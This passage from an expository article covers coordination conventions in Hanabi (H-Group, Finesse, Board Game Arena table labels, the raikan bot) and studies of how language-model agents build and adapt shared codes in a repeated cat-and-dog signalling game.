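- A hint to play a card promises that the team holds any cards that have to come first. If the focus is a red 3 and nobody has played the red 1 or 2, teammates must supply them. They look first among their hinted cards, then play unhinted cards from left to right.

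The last rule produces the finesse, which, like the other rules, favours no colour but depends on agreed positions. A team could just as well discard its newest card first, and some do. In its own description, *Turbo v2*, a rival system for two players, is a "discard oldest" system, in contrast to others that discard the newest.

H-Group's *The Beginner's Guide* estimates that newcomers need about an hour to learn the basics. It compares playing without the basics to people searching for each other in a dark room. The full system is much larger. Chen, who began learning it in 2020, writes of 25 levels of conventions.

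Tables with a newcomer can leave out most of these conventions. H-Group's *How to Join Games* estimates that the group has around 100 players and advises beginners to ask for a "level 1" game. Experienced players usually accept, giving up some of the matched score M for a higher p. H-Group's *Intro & Warning* adds that mistakes and misunderstandings often outweigh the extra efficiency of advanced conventions.

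People can play very well with such a system. In a comment on Chen's post, a player who had recorded about 200 games reported that the best individuals had perfect scores in 80–83% of them and one three-player team in barely 90%, compared with about 96% for the best programs. These experts used the most advanced H-Group conventions and some extra ones of their own, so strangers who had read only the beginner's guide would do worse.

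### When a game has two standards

A published convention helps only if both players have learned the same one. On the website Board Game Arena, people often play with strangers, and the most common system is Finesse. In the forum thread *can there be a way for beginners to learn how to play*, one player warned a newcomer that the H-Group guide overlaps with Finesse but differs in places.

For example, suppose a colour hint points out both a player's newest card and their oldest unhinted one. The hint is about the oldest card under the H-Group rules, but about the newest under Finesse. A player who has carefully studied one system will misread a partner who has studied the other, even though both systems treat the colours alike.

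The site deals with this by letting a table's creator display its convention. Board Game Arena's *Gamehelphanabi* lists "Unspecified", "Finesse", "Layered finesse", "H-Group" and "Other". If the table is "Unspecified", players should assume no conventional moves and ask the host which convention, if any, the table will follow. A short label lets players find out with little effort whether a partner belongs to the share p, and the fallback for unspecified tables is close to the strategy that the symmetry argument supports when no label is available.

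The labels do not prevent every dispute. In *Hanabi*, Will relays reports that some players on the site expect others to know their conventions and ridicule those who don't.

### Can agents use a published convention?

A program can follow a human standard if someone writes the rules into it. According to its documentation, *raikan*, a program that joins tables on request, plays the H-Group system at perhaps the level of an experienced beginner. It can use the basic hints and most finesses, and has occasionally achieved a perfect score. But it does not treat a finessed card as already hinted, so it often wastes another hint on it. It also lacks the conventions for stalling and for protecting unhinted cards. A partner who expects it to follow the whole standard will therefore sometimes be wrong.

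Learning agents can also start from a shared list of conventions. Bredell, Engelbrecht and Schoeman (2024), in *Augmenting the action space with conventions to improve multi-agent cooperation in Hanabi*, added human conventions to the actions agents could choose during training. Each convention specifies when an agent may start it, when others may continue it, and when it ends. After one agent starts a convention, the next gets an extra action that continues it, but may decline if it sees a better option based on the cards visible to it.

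Giving the agents a list of conventions shortened training and raised scores in games with three to five players. Agents from different training runs also cooperated better, which Bredell and colleagues attribute to the well-defined list the agents shared. The agents still had to learn when each convention was useful, but they did not have to invent its meaning.

### Can people read the codes?

People seem willing to give up some efficiency for a code they can understand. Chen reports that the H-Group requires its strategies to be "intuitive and easy to remember", and that strong players avoid even an ideal hint if it is likely to confuse a teammate. Will writes that players generally frown on hat-guessing because it is so strong that it reduces the game to arithmetic. Cox and colleagues think people could learn the recommendation strategy with a little practice, but concede that the information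 strategy is hard to use in a real game.

The codes that neural networks learn come with no such description. Fukushima and Puphal could recover the rule that a colour hint marks a playable card only by comparing thousands of plays with what the hints literally conveyed. A policy that a language model writes as a program is much easier to check. A developer can read in the code that "on" means cat and compare it with another developer's program before running the two together.

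But Hayler and colleagues found that these readable programs relied on brittle conventions more often than text agents did. A readable code helps only if someone compares it with the partner's code and changes one of them.

Text agents do not write out a policy, so people have to rely on their explanations. In the open-weight models that Hayler and colleagues examined, the explanation given before each action closely matched the model's private reasoning, which makes the explanations more credible as a record of how the model chose. But a clear explanation can still describe a code that the partner doesn't share, as when Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 gave reasons for assigning opposite meanings to the light.

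### Learning a partner's code

If players meet for several rounds, a wrong guess at the start need not be costly. Take the cat-and-dog game with a penalty of 5 for revealing. Alice uses her own code from the first round and never changes it, while Bob corrects his interpretation once he sees the payoff. In the worst case they lose 10 in the first round and earn 10 in every later one. Over T rounds that makes

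−10 + 10(T − 1) = 10T − 20

Always revealing earns 5T, so in games of five or more rounds the pair does better with the code, even if they are certain to clash at first. Over ten rounds, the code earns them at least 80, and always revealing earns 50. The threshold for p disappears only because Bob adapts and Alice does not. If neither adapts after a first clash, they lose 100 over the ten rounds.

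Hayler and colleagues' ten-round game tests this ability by shuffling the signals, so a program can't know the code in advance. Gemini's programs averaged 90.5 with separately written Gemini programs and 65.4 with programs by other models, both well above the safe 50. DeepSeek's averaged 8.9 and 30.9, so they would have done better to reveal every time. Adapting helps only if the partner adapts in a compatible way.

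Examples of good play are a weaker substitute for experience with the partner. Hayler and colleagues gave text agents three examples before a single round of cat-and-dog. One showed players building a code over ten rounds, another showed players choosing a safe option, and the third showed an agent retreating from the fragile bridge so that the other could cross first. The agents had to infer the general principle and decide which example applied.

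The results were erratic. With Grok 4.5 as Alice and Gemini 3.1 Pro as Bob, the average score was 4 without examples and −1 with them. The average for two instances of DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 7 to −1, while the average for DeepSeek as Alice and GPT-5.2 as Bob rose from −1 to 6. Each pairing played so few games that a couple of lucky or unlucky signals could explain any of these changes. The examples also contained no information about the code the next partner would use. Agents that learn from a few rounds with that partner would have this information, but Hayler and colleagues leave adaptation across repeated games to future work.
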